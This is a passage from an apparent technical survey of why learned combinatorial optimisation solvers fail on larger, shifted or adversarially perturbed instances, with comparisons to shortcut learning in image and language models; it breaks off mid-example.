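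The arithmetic is correct, but attention spreading can't explain all of the losses. When LEHD and POMO are restricted to 100 neighbours, the number of competing cities stays the same as the map grows, but LEHD's gap still rises from 4.5% to 121.4% and POMO's from 44% to 165%. Attention spreading could still matter when a solver sees the whole map. Restricting LEHD to 100 neighbours lowered its gap at 10,000 cities from 27.2% to 17.4%, but the restriction also ruled out long jumps, so the improvement may have nothing to do with attention.

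A direct test of whether solvers fail because their attention spreads over too many cities would keep the whole map and only increase the attention scores as n grows. The survey by Ba and colleagues describes ICAM, a solver that uses distances when computing attention, which could keep distant cities from competing so strongly for attention. But ICAM is also trained with this design, so good results on large maps would not show that spread-out attention caused other solvers to fail.

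Joshi and colleagues tested a third mechanism, shifts in the typical size of the numbers inside the network. In their networks, each city receives information from the nearest 20% of cities, which means 10 neighbours on a 50-city map and 40 on a 200-city map. If the network adds up this information, the total can be about four times as large on the 200-city map. Taking the mean or the maximum avoids this. All three methods did equally well at the training sizes, but on larger maps adding did worst, even worse than a network that used no information from neighbours.

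They found a similar effect for normalisation. Standard batch normalisation, which uses averages stored during training, did worse on larger maps than no normalisation. Versions that recalculated the averages on the test maps did better. These experiments show that shifting statistics can cause losses, but they covered only networks trained on 20 to 50 cities and tested on up to 200.

Normalisation averages fixed during training probably don't explain POMO's 40.6% gap at 1,000 cities. According to Yi and colleagues, POMO normally uses instance normalisation, which recalculates the averages for every map. Correcting the average and spread of the network's internal values is evidently not enough for it to choose routes well.

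Joshi and colleagues also found that connecting each city to a fixed percentage of the cities improved results on larger maps, while connecting it to a fixed number did not, even though a fixed number keeps neighbourhoods the same size as in training. With a fixed percentage, information needs about the same number of steps to cross a large map as a small one, so a network with few layers can still use information from the whole map.

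### When size is not the only change

Real instances usually differ from the training maps in several ways at once. Yi and colleagues tested POMO on seven sets from the benchmark library CVRPLIB, with 15 to 1,000 nodes and varied layouts, demands and capacities. POMO's overall gap was 11.80%, compared with −0.93% on uniform instances of 100 customers. Part of this difference arises because the CVRPLIB gaps are relative to the best known solutions, while the uniform gaps are relative to a short run of LKH3. The rest could come from any of the differences between the instances, which an overall average does not separate. A POMO network with different normalisation layers, also trained only on uniform instances, had a gap of 7.94% on CVRPLIB.

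Chen and colleagues' results for individual instances show how much a map's layout can add to the effect of its size. BQ's gap was 25% on uniform maps of 10,000 cities but 677% on usa13509, a map of 13,509 places in the United States. INViT's gap on the same map was 13.4%, so a learned solver can find good tours there.

In five pairs of Belgian delivery instances from CVRPLIB, too, other features of an instance seem to matter more than the number of customers once projection has dealt with scale. With projection and several views, LEHD had a gap of 5.7% on the first Leuven instance (3,000 customers) and 7.4% on the first Flanders instance (20,000), but 15.0% on the second Leuven instance (4,000). In every pair, the gap was at least twice as large on the second instance as on the first, although the two usually differ little in size.

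### A shortcut or a failure to extrapolate?

Size failure seems to fit Geirhos and colleagues' definition of a shortcut. The solvers do well on new maps of the training size but badly on larger ones, where a better rule exists. The link between absolute distance and closeness on maps of a fixed size is a plausible spurious regularity. A solver that relied on it would fail on larger maps and recover when the neighbourhood is enlarged, as LEHD does.

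But enlarging the neighbourhood would also let LEHD recover if it had learned no such rule. Training on 100 cities does little to teach a network to distinguish points 0.002 apart, so on a huge map the vectors of the cities around the current one may become hard to tell apart, the problem that Fang and colleagues describe for tightly packed cities. In that case LEHD would be failing to extrapolate, meaning that it has no useful rule for such inputs, rather than relying on the wrong cue.

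The experiment with mixed training sizes somewhat supports this second explanation. Varying the size from 20 to 50 cities changes the average nearest-neighbour distance by a factor of about 1.6, which weakens the link between absolute distance and closeness. If that link were the whole problem, the mixed network should have done better on larger maps than the one trained only on 50 cities, but it didn't. However, the range of sizes was narrow, and the network could have learned a slightly more flexible rule that still fails at 200 cities.

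I think both explanations apply, in proportions that differ between solvers. LEHD's losses on the TSP come mostly from scale, and either explanation fits them. POMO has a scale problem too, but its remaining gap of about 30% suggests that it also handles partly finished neighbourhoods badly, whatever the size of the map.

Shrinking 100-city maps to a tenth of their usual width and recording LEHD's choices could settle why it does worse on larger instances. If LEHD treats everything within a fixed distance as close, it should still tell the cities apart but rank them badly. If its vectors for neighbouring cities have blurred together, it should give those cities almost equal scores.

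## Can small changes with a known answer break a solver?

When a solver fails on clustered or larger maps, many features of the instances have changed at once, and measuring how much worse its solutions are requires a reference solver. Geisler and colleagues instead start from an instance with a known answer and make only small changes that leave the correct answer known. They call such changes sound, and efficient if they don't require running a solver on the changed instance. They then search the sound changes for ones that make a network fail.

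### Changing a formula but not its answer

Their first problem is satisfiability (SAT). A formula is a list of clauses that must all be true. Each clause joins literals with "or", and a literal is a variable or its negation. For example:

(a or b or not c) and (a or c)

Making a and c true and b false satisfies this formula. Under this solution, a is the only true literal in the first clause, while both literals in the second are true.

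For a satisfiable formula, the rule is that literals may come and go as long as every clause keeps at least one that the known solution makes true. We can therefore delete b and "not c" from the first clause and a from the second:

(a) and (c)

The known solution still works. Deleting a from the first clause would break the rule, because the known solution would no longer satisfy that clause. The formula would still have other solutions, such as making all three variables true, but someone would have to search for them.

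Unsatisfiable formulas allow two other kinds of change. Deleting literals removes ways to make a clause true, so the formula stays unsatisfiable as long as no clause becomes empty. Adding clauses adds requirements, so it also keeps the formula unsatisfiable.

### Adding a city to a solved map

For the TSP, Geisler and colleagues add a new city Z to a map with a known optimal tour. Putting Z between cities A and B lengthens a tour by the detour

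D(A, B) = |AZ| + |ZB| − |AB|

Suppose P and Q are neighbours on the old optimal tour, and the detour D(P, Q) is smaller than the detour for every other pair of cities. Then inserting Z between P and Q gives an optimal tour of the enlarged map.

To prove this, take any tour of the enlarged map and call the cities on either side of Z R and S. Removing Z and joining R directly to S leaves a tour of the old cities, which cannot be shorter than the old optimum L*. Therefore

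length with Z ≥ L* + D(R, S) ≥ L* + D(P, Q)

Inserting Z between P and Q gives a tour of exactly this last length, so no tour can be shorter.

With four cities at the corners of the unit square, the optimal tour has length 4. A new city at (0.5, 0.1) adds a detour of 0.02 between the two bottom corners, 0.13 between opposite corners, and at least 0.54 between any other pair. The new optimal tour therefore has length 4.02.

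The condition is stricter than necessary. It fails at (0.5, 0.4) because the detour between opposite corners is only 0.007, compared with 0.28 for the bottom side. But a tour that used the diagonal would cross itself, which an optimal tour in the plane never does. Geisler and colleagues therefore skip pairs of cities that both lie on the outer boundary of the map but aren't neighbours there.

### How badly the networks failed

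An adversarial attack keeps a trained network's weights fixed and changes the instance to increase the error. For maps, Geisler and colleagues move the added cities in the direction that most increases the error and discard any that violate the condition. For formulas, they represent each literal's presence as a number between 0 and 1 during the search, then sample actual formulas and keep the one that produces the largest error.

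One attack targeted NeuroSAT, a 2019 network that passes messages between clauses and literals, then uses a vote to predict whether the formula is satisfiable. Its training formulas had 10 to 40 variables and came in pairs. A generator added clauses until the formula became unsatisfiable, then removed the last clause to get a satisfiable partner. The attack could change 5% of the literals or, for unsatisfiable formulas, add 25% more clauses.

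| NeuroSAT's accuracy | Normal training | 10% more training data | Adversarial fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| New formulas | 89.1% | 89.1% | 89.6% |
| After random sound changes | 86.4% | 86.3% | 87.3% |
| Under attack | 50.0% | 49.6% | 54.0% |

Half of the formulas are satisfiable, so giving the same answer every time would also score 50%. On formulas with 50 to 100 variables, accuracy fell from 81.1% to 39.4%.

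NeuroSAT was most vulnerable on satisfiable formulas, where a single step of the attack cut its accuracy from 79% to 26%. Changing 0.2% of the literals, or two in a formula with 1,000, was enough to make it miss more than half of these formulas. Random changes rarely did as much damage, and matching one attack that changed 5% of the literals took about 9,500 random attempts on average.

For the adversarial fine-tuning in the last column, Geisler and colleagues trained NeuroSAT for ten more epochs and perturbed 5% of the instances. They changed at most 1% of the literals in satisfiable formulas because stronger changes harmed the network. Accuracy on formulas with 100 to 300 variables rose from 64.4% to 67.0%. Fine-tuning therefore also helped on formulas that weren't attacked, but most of the vulnerability to attacks remained.

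Two TSP networks also failed. The first predicts whether a map has a tour no longer than a given length, set 2% above or below the optimum. Adding five cities made it answer wrongly in most cases where such a tour existed. The second, ConvTSP, predicts which links belong to the optimal tour. On 20-city maps, adding five cities raised its optimality gap above 2%. This loss is modest, and the change is not very small, since five cities are a quarter of the original number. However, the attack maximised errors in the predicted links rather than tour length, so it may have missed worse cases.

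All three networks learned from labelled answers, so these results are not direct evidence about reinforcement learning.

### Does robustness have to cost accuracy?

Image classifiers trained to resist attacks often become less accurate on ordinary images. Researchers usually assume that a small change to an image does not change its correct label. If that assumption is wrong, training pushes the classifier towards a wrong answer. Sound changes remove this source of conflict between robustness and accuracy because the label is always correct.

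Geisler and colleagues go further and argue that nothing forces a trade-off between accuracy and robustness in combinatorial problems. Let R(f) be the average error of network f on unchanged instances, and R_adv(f) its average error when an attacker picks the worst sound change. The attacker can always leave an instance alone, so

R(f) ≤ R_adv(f)

If some available network has R_adv = 0, then any network that minimises R_adv also has R = 0. Training for robustness would therefore also give perfect accuracy if it found the minimum.

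The argument assumes that the architecture can represent a network that is right on every instance, both before and after any sound change. Suppose instead that the best available networks are A, with errors of 5% on unchanged instances and 50% under attack, and B, with errors of 10% on unchanged instances and 20% under attack. Choosing B over A would then reduce errors under attack but increase errors on unchanged instances.

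No polynomial-time solver can be right on formulas of every size unless P = NP. A perfect network for formulas of limited size could exist, but it might have to be far larger than NeuroSAT, which got only 89.0% right even on its training data. Geisler and colleagues therefore limit their claim to sufficiently expressive networks.

### Attacks on solvers trained by reinforcement learning

The rule for inserting a city does not depend on how a solver was trained, so one could add cities to a solved map, run POMO on the new map, and calculate how much longer its tour is than the known one. Existing attacks on solvers trained by reinforcement learning use other methods.

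In *A General Framework for Evaluating Robustness of Combinatorial Optimization Solvers on Graphs*, Lu, Li and colleagues (2022) present an attack called ROCO that never makes the best solution worse. They tested it on the asymmetric TSP, where distances can depend on the direction of travel. The attack repeatedly halves the length of one link, up to 20 times. No tour gets longer, so the optimal length can only fall or stay the same. If the solver then returns a longer tour than before, it must have moved further from the optimum, even if the optimum is unknown.

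An attacking network trained by reinforcement learning chooses the links. It needs only the solver's output, so it can attack conventional algorithms too. The table shows how much longer each solver's tours became on average, calculated from the lengths Lu and colleagues report.

| Solver | 20 cities | 50 cities | 100 cities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbour | 12.9% | 10.3% | 5.0% |
| Farthest insertion | 8.6% | 7.0% | 4.9% |
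| MatNet | 0.6% | 2.2% | 2.0% |
| LKH3 | 0.1% | 0.3% | 0.6% |

MatNet, the only solver here trained by reinforcement learning, was more vulnerable than LKH3 but much less vulnerable than the two simple heuristics. The true losses may be somewhat larger, because the optimal tours may have become shorter. Each test set had only 20 instances.

A much more damaging attack appears in Zhou, Cao and colleagues (2024), *Collaboration! Towards Robust Neural Methods for Routing Problems*. It moves the cities to increase a variant of the REINFORCE loss:

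ℓ = (L(π) / b) · log p(π | s)

The symbols mean the same as in the training formula. If the attack pushes cities outside the unit square, it rescales the map to fit. For the CVRP, it changes demands as well as locations. These are POMO's average gaps on 1,000 instances:

| Problem | Uniform instances | Attacked instances |
|---|---|---|
| TSP, 100 cities | 0.14% | 35.80% |
| TSP, 200 cities | 0.74% | 63.48% |
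| CVRP, 100 customers | 1.21% | 3.98% |
| CVRP, 200 customers | 2.12% | 16.17% |

Most of the damage from the attacked maps was specific to POMO. LKH3 had a gap of only 0.002% on the attacked maps with 100 cities. DIMES, another learned solver, had a greedy gap of 19.3% on maps designed to break POMO, but its gap on uniform maps was already 14.7%.

However, these changes are not small, and they are not sound in Geisler and colleagues' sense. Zhou and colleagues set no tight limit on how far cities can move, and they reran Concorde to find the new optimal tours. They argue that a tight limit is of little use in routing, since moving one city slightly can change the optimal tour and every resulting map is a valid instance. But without that limit, the result is closer to a test on a new distribution chosen to be as bad as possible for POMO.

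Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Instance Generation and Robust Training for Neural Combinatorial Optimization*, apply a similar attack to solvers with several objectives, such as minimising both time and cost. These solvers build on POMO and return a set of solutions with different compromises. Hypervolume measures the quality of the set, and is roughly the range of outcomes that at least one solution matches or beats. Under attack, one solver's hypervolume was 4.32% below that of the conventional solver on a CVRP with 100 customers and two objectives. Another solver fell 7.09% short on a knapsack problem, which involves choosing the most valuable items that fit a weight limit. These percentages can't be compared directly with gaps in tour length.

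Liu and colleagues also tested three standard non-uniform distributions and report that these generally reduced performance only slightly. A solver can therefore handle several new distributions and still have weaknesses that a targeted search finds. Liu and colleagues mention shortcut learning as a possible reason for failures on new distributions, but they do not test which cue the solvers use.

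### What retraining on attacked instances shows

Zhou and colleagues then trained POMO further on five million instances, using several methods. These are the gaps on TSP maps with 100 cities:

| Solver | Uniform maps | Maps that broke the original POMO |
|---|---|---|
| Original POMO | 0.144% | 35.803% |
| One network, adversarial training | 0.365% | 0.390% |
| One larger network, adversarial training | 0.335% | 0.406% |
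| Three networks, adversarial training | 0.255% | 0.295% |
| Three networks, collaborative training | 0.118% | 0.236% |

Retraining reduced a single POMO network's gap on the attacked maps from 35.8% to 0.39%. When Zhou and colleagues ran a new attack on the retrained network, its gap was only 0.33%. The architecture was therefore large enough to handle such maps, so its size did not cause the original network's failure.

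However, its gap on uniform maps more than doubled. Zhou and colleagues attribute this trade-off mainly to insufficient capacity, but their comparison gives little support for that, because the larger network did hardly any better with about 3.6 times as many parameters. Using three networks helped more, but the reported result takes the best of their three tours for each map, which is also a form of extra search.

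The mix of training instances is another possible explanation. The basic adversarial training used only attacked maps, so the network may have lost some of what it had learned about uniform ones. The collaborative method trains on uniform maps, attacks on each network, and attacks on whichever network currently does best on a map. A separate small network assigns training instances to each of the three. This method outperformed the original POMO on both uniform and attacked maps.

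Adversarial training alone did not make POMO more robust in general. On maps with an empty hole, a distribution not used in training, the single network's gap rose from 0.238% to 0.364%. With collaborative training, the gap fell to 0.084%, although part of that gain again comes from choosing the best of three tours.

Liu and colleagues trained on equal parts uniform and attacked instances and found no such loss on uniform maps. With 150 cities and two objectives, one solver's hypervolume gap fell from 1.69% to 0.81% on uniform maps and from 1.63% to 0.89% on non-uniform maps. Some of this improvement could come from the additional training itself.

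### A shortcut or a lack of capacity?

A successful attack is weak evidence of a shortcut, since any imperfect solver fails on some instances and the attack searches for them. Lu and colleagues also attacked Gurobi, a conventional commercial solver, on a problem of choosing sets to cover valuable elements. With a one-second time limit, the value of its solutions fell by 24% because it ran out of time. Gurobi had not learned any rule from training instances, so a learned shortcut cannot explain the drop.

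Sound changes keep the answer known, but they can also change how hard the problem is. In the two-clause example, five of the eight assignments satisfied the original formula, but only two satisfy the changed one. NeuroSAT's developers suspect that it answers "satisfiable" only when it has found a solution. If so, an attack that leaves fewer solutions would lower its accuracy even if it relied on no spurious pattern. Geisler and colleagues found that two conventional SAT solvers mostly took no longer on the attacked formulas. But both solvers finished in a fraction of a millisecond, so these times are a poor measure of difficulty.

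Retraining is more informative because POMO's recovery shows that the training distribution caused most of its failure. This fits Geirhos and colleagues' definition of a shortcut but does not identify the feature POMO relied on.

The cause of NeuroSAT's failures is less clear. The model's accuracy was almost the same on training formulas and new ones, which rules out ordinary overfitting. The small recovery after fine-tuning is consistent with a lack of capacity, and Geisler and colleagues lean towards that explanation. However, the fine-tuning was short and used weaker changes than the attack, so a longer run might have recovered more.

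Changes with a known answer could also test for a particular shortcut, such as relying too heavily on nearest neighbours. If the optimal tour goes directly from city P to city Q, a new city can be added anywhere on the line between them without changing the tour's length, and the optimal tour will always visit it between P and Q. If the line passes close to a third city W, the new city's nearest neighbour will be W in some positions and P or Q in others. A solver that takes this shortcut should do worse mainly when W is nearest. If it does equally badly in every position, the cause is more likely to be the extra city itself.

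## Do the same failures appear outside routing?

Apart from the satisfiability network in the previous section and a few side results, the evidence so far comes from routing. Some of those failures could be specific to maps, where adding cities puts the coordinates closer together. Results from packing, graph problems and general-purpose exact solvers can help test this. In the last two, the network only guides a conventional algorithm, which changes the effect of a bad decision.

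### Packing boxes of unfamiliar sizes

In online three-dimensional bin packing, boxes arrive one at a time, and a packer must place each one in a container before seeing the next. It can't move a box afterwards, and the run ends when the next box doesn't fit. The score is utilisation, the share of the container's volume that the boxes fill.

*ASAP* (Fang, Weng and Ban, 2025) tested three box-packing solvers trained by reinforcement learning. All three authors had also worked on the routing solver INViT. The best-known solver, PCT, uses hand-written geometric rules to list up to 50 candidate positions for a box, and a network then picks one. GOPT was designed for containers of various sizes, and AR2L was trained against an attacker that reorders the boxes.

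The container was a cube with sides of 20, and the training boxes had sides of 2, 4, 6, 8 or 10. The researchers used Monte Carlo tree search as a reference, which simulates many possible futures for each candidate position before choosing one. It is too slow for practical use and requires information about which boxes are likely to come.

The table shows by how many percentage points each packer fell short of the tree search. ASAP, the researchers' own method, adds a second network to PCT. The "adapted" column shows ASAP's shortfall after a few minutes of extra training on the new kind of boxes.

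| Sides of the boxes | Tree search | PCT | GOPT | ASAP | ASAP, adapted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 4, 6, 8, 10 (training) | 85.9% | 3.9 | 5.0 | 2.0 | 1.7 |
| 6, 8, 10 | 75.3% | 5.3 | 4.1 | 2.4 | 1.8 |
| 4, 6, 8 | 81.5% | 5.3 | 6.2 | 2.9 | 2.2 |
| 2, 4, 6 | 87.3% | 4.4 | 2.8 | 2.0 | 0.6 |
| 1 to 11 | 68.7% | 6.1 | 6.1 | 5.6 | 3.7 |
| 6 to 11 | 65.3% | 5.1 | 5.4 | 3.8 | 3.1 |
| 1 to 6 | 84.8% | 5.3 | 4.3 | 3.0 | 0.9 |

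PCT's utilisation drops from 82.0% on the training boxes to 60.2% on boxes with sides of 6 to 11, mostly because large boxes leave gaps that nothing can fill. Two boxes with sides of 11, for example, don't fit next to each other in the bin. The tree search used as the reference drops almost as far, so PCT's shortfall against it grows by only 1.2 points on these boxes and by at most 2.2 points on any set. GOPT's shortfall shrinks on three of the six new sets.

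AR2L had the largest single loss. On boxes with sides of 4, 6 and 8, its shortfall rose from 5.5 to 9.4 points, so training against unusual orderings did not prepare it for an unusual mix of sizes.

The tree search is an imperfect reference, with errors in both directions. It has information about which boxes to expect and the packers don't, so part of their shortfall reflects missing information rather than a bad rule. Its simulations also use a trained packer to place the later boxes. If that packer does worse on unfamiliar boxes, the tree search does worse too, and the comparison understates the packers' loss.

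Ignoring narrow gaps could explain at most part of PCT's results. A packer could learn this shortcut in training, where a box with a side of 2 can always turn up to fill such a gap, and it would then pack poorly when the smallest side is 4 or 6. PCT's shortfall does grow more on those two sets (by 1.4 points each) than on boxes with sides of 2, 4 and 6 (0.5 points). However, the pattern reverses when the researchers randomly lengthen or shorten each side by up to half a unit. The shortfall is then largest on the small boxes, where it rises from 3.4 to 5.1 points, and smallest on the large ones, where it rises to 4.1.

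### A short list transfers better than a single choice

Fang and colleagues also looked at which part of the packer's decision goes wrong. They stopped a trained packer partway through a container, tried each of its top-ranked positions, and let it finish packing from each one. They repeated this many times and counted how often its first choice, its second choice and so on led to the fullest container.

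On the training boxes, these frequencies closely matched the probabilities that the network gave to its choices. On other boxes they diverged, most of all when the sides had lengths that never occurred in training. Positions that the network ranked low were still rarely the best ones, so its ranking could still rule out most bad positions, but it was no longer reliable for choosing among good ones.

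A second experiment measured how much utilisation the tree search lost when it considered only the positions PCT proposed instead of all candidate positions. The loss was at most 0.3 points across seven sets of boxes, with and without the random changes in size. On boxes with sides of 1 to 11, PCT alone reached 62.6%, the tree search limited to PCT's proposals reached 68.5%, and the full search reached 68.7%. Nearly all of PCT's shortfall therefore came from how it chose among the positions it proposed.

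Part of this advantage is simple arithmetic. If a network gives the best position a probability p and draws k different positions, the chance that the list includes the best one is at least

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

Suppose a change of boxes lowers p, the chance that a single draw finds the best position, from 0.5 to 0.3, a 40% drop. For a list of three, the guaranteed chance of including the best position falls from about 88% to 66%, a 25% drop. Any network would gain something from using a list, whatever it had learned.

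Limiting the search to the short list might also worsen the result only slightly because many positions are nearly as good as the best. A tree search on a random short list of the same length would have shown how much the network contributed to the result.

ASAP builds on the finding by splitting the decision between two networks, one that proposes a few positions (three in the experiments with whole-number sides) and one that chooses among them. When the boxes change, ASAP trains only the chooser further. On boxes with sides of 1 to 6, this raised utilisation from 81.8% to 83.9%, while the same kind of extra training raised PCT's from 79.5% to 80.3%. In a variant whose original training also included practice at adapting, updating only the chooser raised utilisation by 2.2 points, compared with 1.1 for updating both networks.

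Without adaptation, ASAP's extra network helps it beat PCT on every set, including the training boxes, but doesn't consistently make it more robust to distribution shift. On boxes with sides of 1 to 11, ASAP's shortfall is 3.6 points larger than in training, while PCT's is 2.2 points larger.

ASAP also helps with routing, though it doesn't solve the problem of larger maps. Fang and colleagues fine-tuned a small POMO network on clustered maps of 100 cities, then tested it on clustered maps of 1,000. Without ASAP, fine-tuning raised the gap from 57% to 68%. With it, fine-tuning lowered the gap from 48% to 40%, still far too large to be useful.

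### Ordering the vertices of a graph

An independent set in a graph is a set of vertices with no edges between them, and the problem is to find the largest one. If the vertices are workers and each edge links two workers who can't work together, the answer is the largest possible team.

Cappart, Goutierre and colleagues (2018), in *Improving Optimization Bounds Using Machine Learning*, trained a network to help an algorithm that calculates bounds on this size. The algorithm builds a decision diagram by taking the vertices one by one, deciding whether each is in or out, and keeping track of the situations these decisions can lead to. The number of situations can grow exponentially, so the algorithm limits how many it keeps at each step.

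Merging situations keeps every valid set but lets in some invalid ones, which gives an upper bound. Dropping situations loses some valid sets, which gives a lower bound. Bounds of 40 and 43, for example, would prove that the largest team has between 40 and 43 members. The gap between the bounds depends heavily on the order of the vertices, which the network learned to choose by reinforcement learning. Its reward was the change in the bound after each vertex.

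The training graphs had 90 to 100 vertices. A generator added the vertices one at a time and linked each new vertex to ν earlier ones, favoring those that already had many links. With 100 vertices, ν = 4 gives about 380 edges and ν = 16 gives about 1,340.

On graphs like those in training, the learned order gave better bounds than random orders and three hand-written ordering rules. Even when the algorithm kept only two situations per step, its lower bound equalled the optimum on about 90% of the sparsest graphs and about 30% of the densest.

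Cappart and colleagues then ran the network trained at ν = 4 on sparser and denser graphs, and compared it with networks trained on those graphs to control for the graphs' difficulty. The drop in performance was small at ν = 2 and ν = 8 and grew with distance from the training value. As with POMO on attacked maps, the same architecture did better when trained on the new instances, so the training distribution must have caused the drop.

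These graphs have no coordinates, so the loss cannot come from unfamiliar distances. But the average number of neighbours per vertex rises from about 8 at ν = 4 to 27 at ν = 16. The network may have learned a rule that suits only sparse graphs, or its internal values may shift when a vertex receives information from more neighbours, as happened in the routing experiments by Joshi and colleagues.

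Larger graphs caused less trouble. For upper bounds, the learned order still beat the other rules as the graphs grew, but by a smaller margin, and it performed poorly on graphs far larger than those in training. For lower bounds, it was still the best on the largest graphs tested. One reason may be that this generator hardly changes the average number of neighbours as it adds vertices. At ν = 4, the average is 7.7 with 100 vertices and 7.9 with 500. Most vertices in a larger graph therefore have surroundings similar to those in training, which is not the case in a larger map.

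The learned order also worked when the algorithm had more memory than in training. A network trained with two situations per step still beat the other ordering rules when tested with thousands, and at 10,000 the upper bound was almost exact. But an order learned for upper bounds did about as badly as a random order, or worse, when used for lower bounds, and the reverse was also true. Different orders work well for the two bounds, so this failure isn't a shortcut in the sense used here.

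Cappart and colleagues repeated the training on maximum cut, where the aim is to split the vertices into two groups so that the edges between them have the greatest total weight. The learned order again beat random orders and a rule that takes the vertices with the heaviest edges first. However, they tested it only on graphs from the training generator, so we can't tell from this result whether it transfers to other kinds of graphs.

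### Choosing where an exact solver branches

Many planning problems can be written as mixed-integer linear programs, which minimise a linear cost under linear constraints, with some variables restricted to whole numbers. Exact solvers usually use branch and bound. The solver first ignores the whole-number restriction, which makes the problem easy. If the answer is 2.6 lorries, the solver creates two subproblems, one with at most 2 lorries and one with at least 3, and repeats the process on each. It discards a subproblem once it can show that the subproblem contains no optimal solution.

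Branching on any sensible variable eventually leads to the optimum, but a bad choice can make the search much longer. Strong branching, which tests each candidate and measures how much the bound improves, produces small search trees but takes a lot of time per decision. Most learned branching rules are therefore trained to imitate it in less time. Others are trained by reinforcement learning, with a reward for quickly closing the gap between the best solution found and the bound.

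Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Promoting Generalization for Exact Combinatorial Solvers via Adversarial Instance Augmentation*, tested both kinds on instances much larger than those in training:

| Problem | Constraints in training | Constraints in the largest tests |
|---|---|---|
| Cover every element with the cheapest sets | 500 | 8,000 |
| Accept the most valuable compatible bids | 193 | 1,157 |
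| Decide which facilities to open | 10,201 | 161,701 |
| Find the largest independent set | 1,952 | 11,932 |

They report that learned rules can take considerably longer than the conventional branching rule on unfamiliar instances, especially after training on few instances. The reinforcement learning rule they tested, tMDP+DFS, did worse than both the conventional rule and the imitation rules, as its developers had also found. It therefore had no clear advantage to lose, unlike POMO on uniform maps.

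Their remedy, AdaSolver, trains a second network to make the instances harder by deleting variables, constraints or links between them. A filter rejects changed instances that look too unlike the originals. Unlike Geisler and colleagues' changes to formulas, these changes need not preserve the answer. Rules trained by imitation get new examples from strong branching on the changed instances, and rules trained by reinforcement learning need no examples. Liu and colleagues applied the method to one rule of each kind. They report about 35% less solving time than the conventional solver across several distributions, and better results than other learned rules on the larger instances.

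These gains are hard to attribute to removing shortcuts. With only 1% of the training instances, AdaSolver cut solving time by roughly 40% compared with a standard imitation network, which suggests that ordinary overfitting to a small training set was part of the problem. Liu and colleagues also point out that graph networks cannot distinguish certain highly symmetrical instances. Deleting a few constraints breaks the symmetry, which could help even a network that did not rely on spurious regularities.

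They also prove a bound that separates some of these causes. For imitation, with a loss scaled to be at most 1, it states that with probability at least 1 − δ

test loss − training loss ≤ W + 2R + √( ln(1/δ) / 2n )

W is the distance between the training and test distributions, R measures how easily the network can fit random noise, and n is the number of training instances. At 95% confidence, the last term is about 0.01 for each artificial training set of 10,000 instances and about 0.12 for a real-world set of 98 instances that Liu and colleagues also used. Collecting more instances from the same source shrinks this term but doesn't change W.

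The bound allows losses to grow with distance, as they did in the graph experiment, but it doesn't prove that they will or that AdaSolver reduces them. Liu and colleagues prove that the bound improves if the changed instances cut the distance to the test distribution to a third or less. But the second network has no access to the test distribution and learns only to make training instances harder within limits, so nothing guarantees such a cut.

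### What good transfer has in common

Search does the most to limit the damage. It recovered nearly all of PCT's shortfall. Given enough time, branch and bound reaches the optimum even with a poor branching rule, so a bad rule increases solving time instead of reducing solution quality. Many runs on Liu and colleagues' larger instances hit the time limit, so they had to compare how quickly each rule narrowed the gap between solution and bound. But the tree search for packing depended on knowing the new mix of boxes, which a packer facing a sudden change would not know.

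Features that ignore irrelevant details prevent only the errors those details would cause. A graph network doesn't depend on how the vertices are numbered, and it doesn't use coordinates, but the network that ordered vertices still performed worse when the graphs became denser.

The surroundings of each decision seem to matter more than the size of the problem. Adding vertices barely changed the average neighbourhood and did limited harm, while changing the density altered every neighbourhood and worsened the network's performance, even though the graphs stayed the same size. In routing, INViT and LEHD with enlarged neighbourhoods show the same pattern, since both keep the view around the current city close to that in training. This explanation is less certain for packing. PCT's performance fell little even on box sizes absent from training, perhaps because its hand-written rules removed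 most of the bad positions before the network made a choice.

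## How does this compare with shortcut learning in other deep networks?

When POMO fails on a thin ring of customers, many features of the map have changed at once, so it is hard to tell which ones mattered. Researchers working on images, text and robots can often add or remove one cue without changing the correct answer. Their experiments provide well-documented examples of shortcuts, which make it easier to judge the evidence on solvers.

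### Backgrounds, textures and hospital equipment

Geirhos and colleagues describe image classifiers that recognise cows on grass but not on a beach. Most cows in the training photographs stood on grass, so detecting grass worked almost as well as detecting cows. A classifier may also label a green hillside with no animals as a herd of grazing sheep.

Texture is a less clear-cut case than background. Standard image networks classify a picture of a cat with an elephant's skin texture as an elephant. Unlike the grass behind a cow, fur is part of what distinguishes a cat, so these networks give too much weight to a relevant feature. Routing solvers could be doing the same with nearness.

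Networks can rely on obscure cues in medical imaging. One network detected pneumonia in X-rays from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for example from a metal token visible on the scan. If 40% of one hospital's patients have pneumonia and 2% of another's do, a network can guess the diagnosis fairly well from the hospital alone.

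According to Steinmann and colleagues, training often favours such cues even when the relevant features are also available, because the cues may be easier to learn or the relevant features may be noisier. Both reasons could apply to routing. A solver can compute the distance to the nearest city directly from its input, but the effect of skipping that city on the tour's length depends on all the later choices, and REINFORCE scores only the finished tour.

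### Sentence structure in language models

Language models can rely on a sentence's form at the expense of its meaning. In *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned three sizes of OLMo 2, a family of open language models, on statements that link pairs such as Paris and France. Each kind of fact, such as a place's country or a work's genre, had its own sentence structure, defined as a sequence of parts of speech.

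The researchers then tested the models on facts in their usual structure and in a structure borrowed from another kind of fact. They also kept the usual structure but replaced key words with their opposites. The table shows the share of correct completions.

| Parameters | Usual structure | Borrowed structure | Usual structure, opposite words |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 93% | 42% | 90% |
| 7 billion | 92% | 51% | 90% |
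| 13 billion | 94% | 40% | 93% |

Changing the meaning made almost no difference to the scores, but borrowing a structure roughly halved them. The largest model did best with the usual structure and worst with the borrowed one.

However, the researchers deliberately kept the wording vague, so a typical sentence states only that two things are associated. The structure was therefore one of the few signs of which kind of fact the sentence called for. A sentence about what Paris is associated with also has sensible completions other than "France", so some of the drop may come from ambiguous questions.

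Shaib and colleagues also tested the 7-billion-parameter model on judging the sentiment of short messages, a task in its ordinary training data. When the instructions were reworded with synonyms, the model scored 85% on prompts it had answered correctly in the original wording and 48% on the rest. Part of this difference comes from sorting the prompts by earlier success. They report similar drops for GPT-4o, but call those results speculative because they cannot confirm what data it was trained on.

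### Correct answers that teach the wrong rule

A small reasoning task called LEGO isolates a shortcut more cleanly. Zhang, Backurs and colleagues (2022), in *Unveiling Transformers with LEGO*, gave networks chains of assignments in random order, such as

d = −c; b = −a; a = +1; c = +b

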